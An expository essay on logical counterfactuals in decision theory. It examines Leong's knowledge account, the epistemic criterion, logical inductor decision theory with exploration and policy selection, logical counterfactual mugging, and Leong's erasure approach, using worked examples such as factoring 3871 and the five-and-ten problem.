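The first commenter argued that an agent that believes in determinism will miss out on utility, because it will try to find out which world it is in instead of choosing the best one. Such an agent would do badly if it stopped comparing its options, but determinism gives it no reason to stop, because the comparison is part of what determines its choice.

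Another weakness in Leong's broader argument is that determinism does not make other choices logically impossible. It means that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one choice, but either of these could have been different. Determinism does cause trouble for ordinary counterfactuals. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) considers two claims about a person in a deterministic world: a different choice would have broken no law of nature, and it would have left the initial conditions of the universe unchanged. Both seem true, but standard theories have to deny one of them, and Gallow proposes a theory that keeps both. A program's output raises a separate problem, because the code and input fix the output whatever the laws of nature or the initial conditions. The case for the knowledge account therefore doesn't need determinism, at least for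 programs.

### The epistemic criterion

*A useful level distinction*, a post that Leong cites, describes the general idea behind the knowledge account. Someone who imagines that 247 is prime (it is 13 × 19) is varying her own model of the world, not describing an inconsistent universe. Other people might use other models or vary them in other ways. CDT specifies both the model (a causal graph) and how to vary it (by setting one node). An account of logical counterfactuals would need to specify both as well.

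A LessWrong user proposed a rule, the epistemic criterion, for which variations to allow. Under this rule, a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent explicitly knows. The agent may suppose anything it doesn't explicitly know to be false. Explicit knowledge includes what the agent has already worked out and anything it could work out with negligible effort, but not every logical consequence of what it knows.

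Slepnev's version of proof-based UDT needed a halting oracle to keep the agent's output unprovable. Under the epistemic criterion, an ordinary program can suppose different outputs until it finishes its calculation.

Under this criterion, a supposition should change only the facts that depend on it, and it should not allow the agent to derive everything. This is hard to achieve in a graph of all the truths of arithmetic, with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences that follow from it. If you replace "2 + 2 = 4" with "2 + 2 = 5", the change spreads to nearly every sum, because you can rewrite other sums to include 2 + 2. You would have to change the axioms to make the graph consistent again, and it would then describe a different system. If you keep the axioms, you get a contradiction, from which every sentence follows by the principle of explosion.

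The proposed solution is to draw a graph of only what the agent explicitly knows. For example, an agent that has never tried to factor 3871 can suppose that 3871 is prime and infer that 11613, which is 3 × 3871, is not prime. If the agent later finds that 3871 = 7 × 7 × 79, it drops the supposition and whatever relied on it.

The example needs a small repair because its conclusion, that 11613 is not prime, doesn't depend on the supposition that 3871 is prime. Since 11613 is a multiple of 3, it isn't prime either way. A better consequence of the supposition is that 11613 has exactly four divisors: 1, 3, 3871 and 11613. It actually has twelve, because 11613 = 3 × 7 × 7 × 79. Once the agent has factored 3871, it should give up the claim about four divisors but keep the claim that 11613 is not prime, which has independent support, and the rule allows for this.

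With this repair, the example shows how both aims can be met together. The supposition changes what the agent believes about the divisors of 11613, but not what it believes about 2 + 2, because the agent knows of no connection between the two. And as long as the agent doesn't know that 3871 has other divisors, it can't derive everything else from a known falsehood.

The same method applies to decisions. While a program is still computing A(x), it can suppose either that A(x) = 1 or that A(x) = 2. If it knows that the predictor ran A on x, it can infer that the closed box is full under the first supposition and empty under the second. This inference relies on a general fact about the predictor, much as the one about 11613 relies on a general fact about multiplication. The criterion doesn't supply such facts, so if the program hasn't worked out that the predictor's code is equivalent to A,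 the criterion also permits it to suppose that A(x) = 2 and the closed box is full. In the Cooperation Game, Player 2 avoids this difficulty because she learns of the match from the same-choice message.

### Agents that foresee their own choice

Once an agent knows what it will do, the epistemic criterion rules out every other choice. In Leong's post, for example, if Player 2 receives both messages, she can infer that she will choose A. Leong says that the problem is then trivial and that Player 2 doesn't need logical counterfactuals.

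This seems harmless in the original game, because A is the best choice anyway. In the variant, the two messages together leave her with A against A, which yields 10, although B against A would yield 12. If both messages are true, she will choose A, but knowing this doesn't give her a reason to choose A, and the criterion can't provide one.

Agents may often be able to predict their own choices. Leong later pointed out that an agent that knows it maximises utility can do this whenever its options aren't tied. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and stays certain under every supposition. If she also worked out what FDT recommends, the epistemic criterion would leave her with only one option. FDT itself would still let her compare her options, because she can set her function's output to a value she knows it doesn't have.

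One reply is that the agent needs to compare alternatives only while it is deliberating. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a deterministic program that chooses an action by searching for proofs up to a limited length. The program has its own source code but has not yet worked out what the code does, so it can compare actions that it will never take.

This reply works for a program that acts as soon as it finishes its search. It doesn't help an agent that foresees its choice early, such as a person who has declined the same offer every morning for years and wonders whether she should keep declining it. It also doesn't help observers. The post concedes that its method explains only an agent's counterfactuals about itself, and that an agent would fail if it reasoned about another agent in the same way.

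Leong changed position in response to such cases. In the 2019 post, some logical counterfactuals are relative to an imagined state of knowledge, in which the agent knows less than it actually does and several choices are open again. This abandons the simplest version of the knowledge account, in which logical counterfactuals depend only on the agent's actual ignorance.

Some evidence from language also counts against the simplest version. A teacher who has just factored 3871 on the board can say, "If it had been prime, it would have had only two divisors." Her students will understand her, although everyone in the room knows that it isn't prime. Dohrn's *Are Counterpossibles Epistemic?* examines the proposal that counterpossibles seem informative only because people read them epistemically. People's judgements about a counterpossible might depend on their judgements about a related indicative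 conditional, in this case "if 3871 is prime, it has only two divisors". Dohrn doubts the proposal, partly because the judgements tend to stay the same when people are clear that they mean the metaphysical reading. The teacher might still be describing what someone would infer before factoring the number, which is close to Leong's revised view. That explanation is less convincing if she insists that she means the number and not anybody's beliefs about it.

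### Where explicit knowledge ends

The epistemic criterion also needs a boundary between what an agent explicitly knows and what it could easily infer. It takes very little work to show that 3871 isn't prime: 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, but the next prime, 7, does (7 × 553 = 3871). A computer would do this with negligible computation, so under the definition of explicit knowledge it already knows that 3871 isn't prime. The example therefore works for a person without a calculator but not for most of the programs that decision theorists have in mind.

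If we counted only what the agent has written down as knowledge, and excluded easy inferences, an agent with "7 × 553 = 3871" in its memory could still validly suppose that 3871 is prime, just because it had not yet written "3871 is not prime".

Explicit knowledge also cannot include everything that is one easy step away from other explicit knowledge. Every step in tracing a program is easy, so if A takes forty steps to produce its output, an agent that explicitly knew the result of each step as soon as it knew the one before would know A(x) before it began to deliberate. It would be logically omniscient about its own code. The limit therefore has to apply to the total amount of work, and someone has to choose it.

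Sometimes this choice doesn't matter. Suppose it takes five steps to infer the predictor's forecast from a supposed value of A(x), and forty steps to compute A(x). Any limit from five to thirty-nine steps lets the agent work out both payoffs without finding out which supposition is false. But if the predictor's code looks different from A, and showing that the two are equivalent takes two hundred steps, no limit works, because any limit that lets the agent connect its output to the prediction also lets it compute its output.

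An agent might avoid this by using its steps to examine the predictor's code before it traces its own. This fits one commenter's description of counterfactuals on Leong's post, in which the theorems an agent will prove before it decides form a small, finite tree inside the infinite tree of everything it could prove, and the agent can change the small tree's shape by choosing where to explore. Examining the predictor first would solve the problem of the two hundred steps, but it makes the valid suppositions depend on the order in which the agent thinks. Two agents with the same information and amount of time could then reach different conclusions about what would happen if they two-boxed.

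Defenders of the criterion can answer that a vague boundary is acceptable if the recommendation stays the same wherever we reasonably draw it. In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, Bunthut hoped for a similar result, a proof that all suitable ways of blocking inferences give the same answer. Such a proof would make the limit harmless in cases like the first, where a wide range of limits works, but it couldn't help in cases where no limit works.

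The criterion does allow a good answer to the worry about explosion. If the agent derives "2 + 2 = 5" from the supposition that 3871 is prime, it can conclude that 3871 isn't prime, because it already knows that 2 + 2 = 4. It then drops the supposition, so it never goes on to derive everything. But it may have acted on an earlier conclusion before it found the contradiction, and the criterion doesn't make those earlier conclusions reliable.

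According to the reply in *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, truly logical counterfactuals make sense only for agents with limited resources, which can't settle every necessary truth. If so, any theory of them will need an account of how much an agent has worked out, and the epistemic criterion is no worse than its rivals in this respect. The reply adds that almost no aspect of limited rationality has a satisfactory theory yet.

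The criterion is also all or nothing. An agent that has tried to divide 3871 by 2, 3 and 5 without success has some evidence that the number is prime. Until the agent tries 7, the criterion treats it the same as an agent that has tried nothing.

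## Degrees of belief about logical facts, and how much reasoning to set aside

An agent with degrees of belief about logical facts can use evidence of this kind. About 12% of the whole numbers near 3871 are prime, and the share rises to about 45% among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. An agent that has checked only those three divisors could therefore give "3871 is prime" a probability of 45%, then lower it to zero when it finds that 7 divides 3871. It could also assign a probability to each possible output of its own program, and to each payoff given that output, and compare its options without proving anything about them.

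The usual assumption of logical omniscience rules out uncertainty about logical facts. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object that this assumption is unrealistic when someone offers the agent a bet on a remote digit of pi, and that it leads to contradictions when the agent's surroundings can contain a description of the agent. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) introduces the subject with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody knows this digit, and 10% for each of the ten possible digits seems a sensible answer.

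### Prices for unproved sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method for assigning such probabilities, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states it more briefly. The method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 45 cents stands for a probability of 45%. The market has these parts:

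- **A deductive process**, which is in effect a theorem prover for some trusted theory, such as PA. It publishes more theorems each day.
- **Prices.** Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share in the sentence φ on day *n*.
- **Traders**, which are programs that read the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, where "efficiently computable" means roughly that the trader's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. A process that produces such prices is called a logical inductor.

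Suppose a share in P costs 30 cents and a share in not-P costs 50 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents, and exactly one of them is worth $1. If the prices stayed like that, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and make unlimited money, so the criterion requires that the prices eventually add up to $1. Or suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents for digits that nobody had yet computed. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s. If that frequency holds, a trader who sells these shares gains an average of about 20 cents on each as the theorem prover reaches the digits. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents long before anyone computes the digit.

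*Logical Induction* proves that a computable process can meet the criterion. For any trader, there are prices that its strategy treats as correct, so it makes no trades at them. The construction merges the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices that leave the supertrader nothing to exploit. But the guarantee concerns the long run, so it doesn't limit how wrong a price can be on any particular day. The construction is also far too slow for practical use.

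### Acts the agent never takes

An agent can calculate conditional probabilities by dividing these prices. If a share in "A outputs 1" costs 40 cents and a share in "A outputs 1 and the payoff is $1,000,000" costs 39 cents, the probability of the million given an output of 1 is 0.39/0.40, or 97.5%. The agent can then choose the act with the highest conditional expected payoff, as EDT recommends.

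The ratio is undefined when the price of "A outputs 1" is zero, and it can be badly wrong when the price is close to zero. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this with the choice between a $5 and a $10 bill. Traders can make conditional bets on what each bill would yield, and if the agent doesn't take that bill, the bet is void and the trader gets its stake back. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing. No other trader has enough money to change the prices, so the agent, which consults them, takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 was accurate and its bet on the $10 is void, so it has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day. These prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, yet the agent never takes the $10.

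A commenter on the post suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that each bill might be taken. Another replied that this would not help, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, not if the market merely considers this possible. A third comment pointed out that an inductor that assigns probability 1 to everything already proved would solve this problem, since each bill's value is easy to prove. Garrabrant's example stands in for harder choices, in which the agent cannot prove the results of its actions and has to generalise from similar cases.

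The usual fix is to make the agent explore, which means that in a small fraction ε of cases it ignores its expectations and tries some other act. The bad trader's bets on the $10 then sometimes count, and the trader runs out of money. Garrabrant confirms that the exploring agent learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of cases.

The agent can explore without a source of randomness by exploring on day *n* whenever a sentence S is true, where S states that the price of S on day *n* is below ε. If the market reliably priced S well below ε, S would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the market reliably priced S above ε, S would be false and traders would profit by selling it. So the price stays near ε, and nobody with computing power similar to the inductor's can predict which days the agent will explore.

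If an agent makes many decisions, exploring will sooner or later lead it into a disaster. A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a 2018 post by the LessWrong user Nisan, objected that good decisions shouldn't need a trembling hand, and that the agent's natural uncertainty about what it will decide should be enough. Another commenter answered that gamblers facing several slot machines have to try the ones that look worse, or they may never find out that they misjudged them. This is a good reason to explore when there are many rounds and early rounds provide information for later ones, but it doesn't justify exploring in a single decision just to give a conditional probability a value.

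### When the predictor cannot foresee the exploring

Exploration also gives the wrong answer in some problems with predictors. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent keeps the bill it takes and gets a much larger reward for being expected to take the $5. Let the reward be $100 times the probability that the predictor gives to the $5. The predictor uses the same inductor as the agent, so she cannot tell when it will explore. If the agent takes its less usual bill 1% of the time, the payoffs are:

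| | Payoff if it takes the $5 | Payoff if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent usually takes the $5 | $104 | $109 |
| Agent usually takes the $10 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 finds that it gets $5 more whenever it explores by taking the $10, so it switches to the $10. The predictor comes to expect this, and the agent ends up with $11 instead of $104. Its conditional expectations are accurate in both rows, but they describe what happens when it takes the other bill unexpectedly, so it never learns what would happen if it took that bill predictably.

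Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice from a general understanding of how it chooses. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation before deciding, so it knows whether the closed box is full. On the rare days when the agent explores, her forecast is the same as it would have been otherwise, so two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. The agent learns to two-box, the predictor learns to expect it, and the agent gets $1,000 a day. A less powerful agent that couldn't work out her forecast and reliably one-boxed would get $1,000,000.

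If the predictor could foresee the exploring, the agent would learn that one-boxing goes with a full box, because the box would be full on the days when it explored by one-boxing. Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) suggests a way to arrange this. The agent decides using an early stage of its inductor, which has run for much less time than the agent has available, and explores on days that this early stage cannot predict but a predictor with a little more time can. The early stage then learns the connection between one-boxing and a full box.

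The drawback is that the agent decides with less intelligence than it has. If the inductor can run for a million days, and the early stage gets only the base-2 logarithm of that, the agent chooses using about 20 days of trading. It also can't pass the question to the later stage, which has determined whether today is an exploring day and so again gives some acts a probability near zero. Nisan built a small model of this dilemma. An agent receives accurate prior beliefs about its own behavior and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. It has to state what each act would lead to. It does fairly well if it ignores the observation, but it wastes information. If it updates, it no longer has conditional probabilities for the acts it now knows it won't take.

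Demski therefore has the early stage choose a policy, which specifies how the agent will respond to whatever it works out later. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, also from 2017, applies this to Agent Simulates Predictor. The early stage can choose to one-box regardless of what the agent later discovers about the forecast. If the predictor has enough time to reproduce that choice, she foresees one-boxing and fills the box. The agent then learns that the box is full but still takes only that box. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95%.

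Exploring policies also works better than exploring single acts in games. An agent that explores by predictably cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma invites the other player to defect, and so learns to defect too. It could instead explore the policy of cooperating with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other player cooperating. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate, although Demski admits that a shrewd one might hold out for better terms.

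Agents that rely on proofs cannot easily copy this method. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains that such an agent would have to reason long enough to verify that the predictor makes no mistakes, but stop while the predictor could still prove what the agent would do. The version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length makes it very unlikely that such a stopping point exists. A logical inductor doesn't need to verify the predictor's reasoning, because it can learn to trust the predictor's conclusions.

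Policy selection fails in Troll Bridge, and Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" that offers little insight. But he draws from it the lesson that an agent inside a decision problem can recover much of an outsider's view by going back to a state in which it didn't yet know what it would do. There are many such states, one for each amount of computation, and Demski thinks none of them is the correct one. This is close to Leong's revised position that a logical counterfactual is relative to an imagined state of knowledge. That position leaves open which state to imagine, and in Agent Simulates Predictor the choice changes the agent's payoff by $999,000.

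### What to keep from later reasoning

Going back to an earlier state of knowledge gives the agent conditional probabilities, but these don't determine which later discoveries still hold in the alternative it is considering. Suppose a coin has landed under a cup. You guess heads, somebody lifts the cup, and the coin shows tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails?

The obvious answer is tails. It holds the coin fixed and changes the guess. But you could instead hold fixed whether the guess and the coin differ. They did differ, so if you had guessed tails, the coin would have shown heads. That sounds silly, yet nothing in the probabilities counts against it:

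| Your guess | Coin | Do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | no | 1/4 |
| heads | tails | yes | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | yes | 1/4 |
| tails | tails | no | 1/4 |

Whatever you guess, the coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and equally likely to match your guess or differ from it. So nothing in the table distinguishes "the coin shows tails" from "the guess and the coin differ".

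Your knowledge of how the coin got there determines the answer. It landed before you spoke, and your guess didn't influence it. Suppose instead that a prankster foresaw your guess, tossed a second coin to decide whether to match it, and placed the first coin under the cup accordingly. The table would be the same, but the right answer would be "heads", because the second toss stays fixed.

For logical facts, an inductor provides only the equivalent of the table. Suppose the agent discovers, late in its reasoning, that the predictor's program outputs "one-box". To evaluate two-boxing, it still has to choose between keeping that output and keeping the match between forecast and choice, just as it did with impossible worlds. Holding the simpler fact fixed would not settle the choice, because which fact is simpler depends on which facts the description treats as basic. If "the guess and the coin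 differ" is a basic fact, then the side the coin shows is a compound one, worked out from the guess and the difference.

An agent can avoid the question by using the early state to choose a policy that specifies how to respond to later discoveries. It then needs only the early conditional probabilities. But it has to decide how early that state should be, and it may have to follow the policy even when what it has since learned favors a different action.

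### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Suppose you know all this and the coin has landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays. UDT pays because it chooses its policy from that earlier standpoint.

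The logical version replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi that you have not computed. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If it is even, Omega gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid had it been odd. Before you compute the digit, the value of being an agent that pays is:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Then you compute the digit and it is odd. Paying now costs you $100, and the case in which you would have received $10,000 is mathematically impossible.

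An agent can learn the digit just by thinking, so refusing to update on observations is not enough. A logically updateless agent also chooses its policy from a state in which it has not yet done certain calculations. Under the epistemic criterion, however, an agent that knows the digit is odd can no longer suppose that it is even, so it has no reason to pay.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying by imagining an AI that has to write its own successor. The successor will face Omega and, unlike the AI, will have enough computing power to find the digit. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays. Having it pay amounts to a bet on the digit, with $10,000 to win and $100 to lose. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi would take that bet, so it writes a successor that pays. If it would refuse to pay in the successor's place, it is choosing a different rule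 for the successor than for itself.

This is a good argument for committing to pay before finding out the digit. It has less force for an agent that made no commitment and already knows that the digit is odd. Such an agent can agree that committing in advance would have been better and still see no reason to give up $100. Garrabrant answers that if an agent would want to replace its own decision theory, that theory is defective, even if the agent never gets the opportunity to replace it.

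Garrabrant's own example makes the problem look less exotic. The agent knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the predictor doesn't know, and again chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $1,000, provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that takes the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 gets $5 half the time and $1,010 the other half, averaging $507.50. But an agent that updates on the bit always takes the $10, because it has no reward to gain when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. It gets $10 every time. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who act the same whether or not they have a secret, so that they can keep one when they do.

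### What Omega has to imagine

Omega's offer depends on what the agent would do if the digit were different. In the coin version, Omega can run the agent's program on the false report that the coin landed tails and see whether it pays. In the digit version, the agent may check the report. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the problem is then ill-defined. If the digit is even, a correct check would show that it is even, so there is no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that it is odd. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* proposes assigning a degree of quality to theories that may be inconsistent, but reports a similar difficulty, because Omega still has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

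If Omega only tells a copy of the agent that the digit is odd, and the copy doesn't check, the difficulty disappears. Omega has run the program on a different input, and what the program does with that input is an ordinary mathematical fact, so nobody has to suppose anything impossible.

If the agent does check, Omega could alter the check. If the agent's code calls a procedure, Pi(n), to compute the digit, Omega can replace the result with an odd number and run the rest of the program unchanged. This works when the code has a clearly marked place where it computes the digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that a logical inductor has no such place. Its traders include every efficient method of computing the digit, including ones that work on encrypted numbers, estimate by random sampling, or test themselves for tampering. To make all of them give consistent false results, Omega would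 have to change more and more of mathematics.

Omega could alter only the calculations that are easy to find, but then the outcome depends on how the agent computes the digit. Suppose the digit is even and two agents have the same policy, which is to pay only if they can tell that they are inside Omega's simulation, where paying costs nothing. One agent computes the digit in an obscure way that Omega misses. In the simulation, it still finds that the digit is even, realises it is in the simulation, and pays, so Omega gives it $10,000. The other agent computes the digit in an obvious way, so Omega's alteration deceives it. It concludes that the digit is odd, refuses to pay, and gets nothing.

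*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that logical updatelessness is about influencing the calculation that a predictor runs, rather than caring what happens in mathematically impossible worlds. Likewise, on the knowledge account, the agent doesn't need to believe in such worlds. But the paper's conclusion means that the agent's ignorance isn't enough to determine the counterfactual. In the digit version of the mugging, the counterfactual depends on Omega's method.

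### How early to choose

Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no suitable prior for UDT to return to, because its later prices don't come from updating fixed starting probabilities. Researchers tried to use a universal inductor as the prior. This is roughly an inductor that has been given no theorems, and conditioning it on the theorems of PA makes it behave like an inductor for PA. But as *Doubts about Updatelessness* explains, its traders calculate even without any input. Given enough of the early digits of pi, it assigns a high probability to the true value of a distant one. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes the mistake as confusing ignorance of which theory is true with ignorance of what a computation will output.

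Policy selection uses an early stage of the inductor in place of the missing prior. In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, an agent using policy selection pays as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute.

The objection is that an agent that has done less reasoning also knows less about how programs behave. To see that paying is worth $4,950, the agent at the early stage has to know that Omega's program simulates it and hands over the money. Suppose working this out takes 1,000 steps and computing the digit takes 1,000,000. At any stage between those two points, the agent would favor paying, and for the right reason. But suppose Omega uses the third decimal digit of pi, which is 1. An agent that hasn't learned that digit is unlikely to understand Omega's program, so there may be no stage at which paying looks sensible to it. At an earlier stage, the agent might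 just as easily favor paying someone who offers nothing in return.

Demski accepts this trade-off. To pay when the digit is easier to compute, an agent has to set aside more of its reasoning and take crazier possibilities seriously, and he has no rule for where to stop. In the discussion of his post, he said that an agent that sets aside too much may hand control to beings that don't exist, while one that sets aside too little may miss chances to cooperate.

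Richard Ngo suggested letting a still earlier stage decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra levels protect the agent from knowing too much too soon, but also give more power to a very early stage that makes silly decisions. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this trade-off is fundamental. An agent can't learn everything first and then choose which facts to act on, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned. In his work with Demski on logical inductors, what to update on remained a free parameter.

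Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which responses should depend on which information, and may decide badly. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has thought for three seconds might commit to going straight, fearing that further thought would reveal that the other driver had already committed, and the two will crash if both reason this way.

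One commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in the logical version of counterfactual mugging, which the commenter accepted because such problems seem rare. It would presumably also do badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, where it would learn the forecast by calculation and then two-box. Soto doubted that calculation and observation are sharply distinct, and he expected some agents to exploit others that updated only on calculations. The commenter replied that the distinction is clear enough for any agent with a defined channel for its observations.

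Other proposals make the commitment partial. Soto describes open-minded updatelessness as a search for limited commitments that look beneficial given current knowledge about games. He also mentions then-unpublished results by Diffractor, which suggest that updateless policies need not be hard to compute and can do well in the long run. These results assume that there is little information the agent would be better off not having.

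*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a more precise rule, at least for simple cases. The agent should update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's supposition and choose a policy for the rest. In the paper's example, an auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. The predictor asks the agent for $1 if the second bit is 0. If the second bit is 1, she gives the agent $2, provided it would have paid had the bit been 0. An agent that always pays gets an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

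Now suppose the agent looks at the auxiliary bit before deciding whether to pay. If the bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. An agent that pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1 gets an average of $0.625, so looking is worthwhile. This assumes that the predictor changes only the second bit when she asks what the agent would have done. If she changes the auxiliary bit as well, the agent should choose its policy before it looks.

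The rule requires knowing what the predictor holds fixed, rather than how much the agent should forget. The problem's description gives this information in the example, but an agent that has to find it by studying the predictor's code may learn the digit in the process.

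## Forgetting the choice to get consistent alternatives

Leong's revised account, from January 2019, is meant for agents that foresee their own choice and so have no alternatives left to compare. The agent erases some of what it knows until several choices are again consistent with the rest, and then compares those choices. It doesn't need to have ever been in this state of ignorance, as long as it can imagine being in it.

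This covers the teacher who has just factored 3871, since she can set the factorisation aside. An observer who has run a program to the end can likewise set aside its output and ask how a different choice would have turned out.

Leong compares erasure with a suggestion by the LessWrong user Shminux that logical counterfactuals belong to low-resolution models of the world. But Leong would forget specific facts, chosen so that losing them does not affect the outcome, rather than just add noise to the model.

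### Raw counterfactuals and decision counterfactuals

Leong uses the term "raw counterfactual" for an alternative model of the world that is consistent throughout. You build one by starting with a causal model of the actual world and swapping or altering parts of it. If the model contains a prisoner who defects, a raw counterfactual in which she cooperates must also give her a past that leads her to cooperate.

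CDT uses what Leong calls decision counterfactuals, which change the act but nothing before it. Up to the moment of choice, the prisoner is the kind of person who defects, and then she "magically" cooperates.

Leong thinks decision counterfactuals are useful because they approximate raw ones. Imagining a complete history that ends with a driver turning left at a junction instead of right would take a lot of work and more data than anyone has. It is easier to imagine that she turns left at the last moment. The results are the same as if she had always been going to turn left, as long as nothing else important depended on what kind of driver she was. In Newcomb's problem, the approximation fails because the prediction depends on what the player was like earlier.

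Leong also calls decision counterfactuals inconsistent, which is too strong. In a deterministic world, a prisoner who cooperates for no reason breaks the laws of nature, but not the laws of logic. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* says that many philosophers think CDT is in trouble if a different choice would have required either a broken law or a different beginning of the universe, and it describes Gallow's attempt to avoid both as unconvincing. A causal decision theorist can say that she prefers decision counterfactuals, which break a law, to raw counterfactuals, which change the past, because nothing she does now influences the past.

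Leong replies that causal decision theorists wrongly believe they can change their decision without changing the prediction. An agent was only ever going to make one decision, so deciding doesn't change anything. He suggests saying "shift counterfactuals" instead of "change a decision". The agent is comparing two complete worlds, and the predictions differ because the agents in them differ, so a one-boxer can reason this way without believing in backward causation. This doesn't refute the two-boxer, who will say that Leong is comparing kinds of people when the question was about acts.

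### Putting another function in place of f

FDT comes closer to a raw counterfactual because it changes the function's output everywhere, so the prediction and the choice agree. But the agent still contradicts the facts by supposing that f(x) = b when f(x) is actually a.

Leong treats this supposition as an informal way of asking what would happen if another function, f′, replaced f in the agent and in every process that subjunctively depends on f. The new function must satisfy f′(x) = b and otherwise resemble f. If f one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, then f′ two-boxes, the predictor has examined an agent that runs f′, and the agent finds $1,000. This involves no contradiction because f still outputs *a*, though nobody in the imagined world is running it.

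Schwarz and Kocurek also considered agents of a different kind, but their proposals left the other player unchanged in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Leong avoids this by making the substitution in the twin as well. But his method then needs a way to decide which processes get the substitution, and Leong himself describes the problem of logical counterfactuals as working out which processes depend on which. The decision is easy for an exact copy, and for a predictor whose program takes the agent's code as input, since you can give that program the code for f′ and see what it forecasts. It is harder for a near-twin who runs a slightly different function, g, because replacing f with f′ doesn't determine whether to replace g, or with what.

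Leong also leaves open how closely f′ must resemble f. One candidate for f′ agrees with f on every input except x, while another two-boxes in every problem that involves a predictor. Both satisfy f′(x) = b, but they may behave differently later.

The substitution fits the knowledge account if the agent forgets which function it is running and remembers only that it is running one of several, including f′. As far as the agent then knows, it could be running any of them.

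Leong contrasts this with what he calls the paraconsistent approach, which keeps the false equation and tries to stop the agent from deriving nonsense from it. He includes the chicken rule here, although it doesn't use paraconsistent logic. He grants that the approach is easier to use informally and may be easier to program, but thinks it has to be justified in terms of raw counterfactuals. In his view, proof-based methods are tricks that let an agent act as though it had forgotten something, which is a reasonable description of the chicken rule.

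### How to erase

Leong describes erasure informally and mostly through examples. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Collect what the agent knows about its situation and about itself.
2. If several choices are consistent with all of this, compare them. There is no need to erase anything.
3. If only one choice is consistent, erase the facts that rule out the others, along with any that would give the choice away.
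4. For each choice that is now open, describe a complete and consistent world, including everything that depends on the agent's function.
5. Pick the choice whose world is best.

If no erasure produces consistent alternatives, Leong concludes that the situation isn't a decision problem.

Whether the third step is necessary depends on who is asking. In what Leong calls an external problem, an observer outside the situation asks which decision maximises utility. The observer's goals need not be the agent's. In Newcomb's problem, she can compare agents who one-box with agents who two-box, see that the one-boxers get more, and stop at step 2. In a reflective problem, an agent that knows its own source code considers its own choice. If it maximises utility, it is asking which decision maximises utility *for a utility maximiser*. Unless some options tie, it finds only one consistent option.

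In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that reasons by proof can end up with the $5 because of a spurious proof about the $10. An agent that believes it maximises utility has the opposite difficulty, since taking the $10 is the only act consistent with what it believes. Leong's agent forgets everything about itself except that it is some strategy that takes the $5 with probability *p* and the $10 with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected payoff is:

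5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

This is highest when *p* = 0, so the agent takes the $10. The agent can't construct the spurious proof, because the proof requires deriving the agent's act from its code, which the agent has set aside. The agent also doesn't need to explore by taking the $5 now and then.

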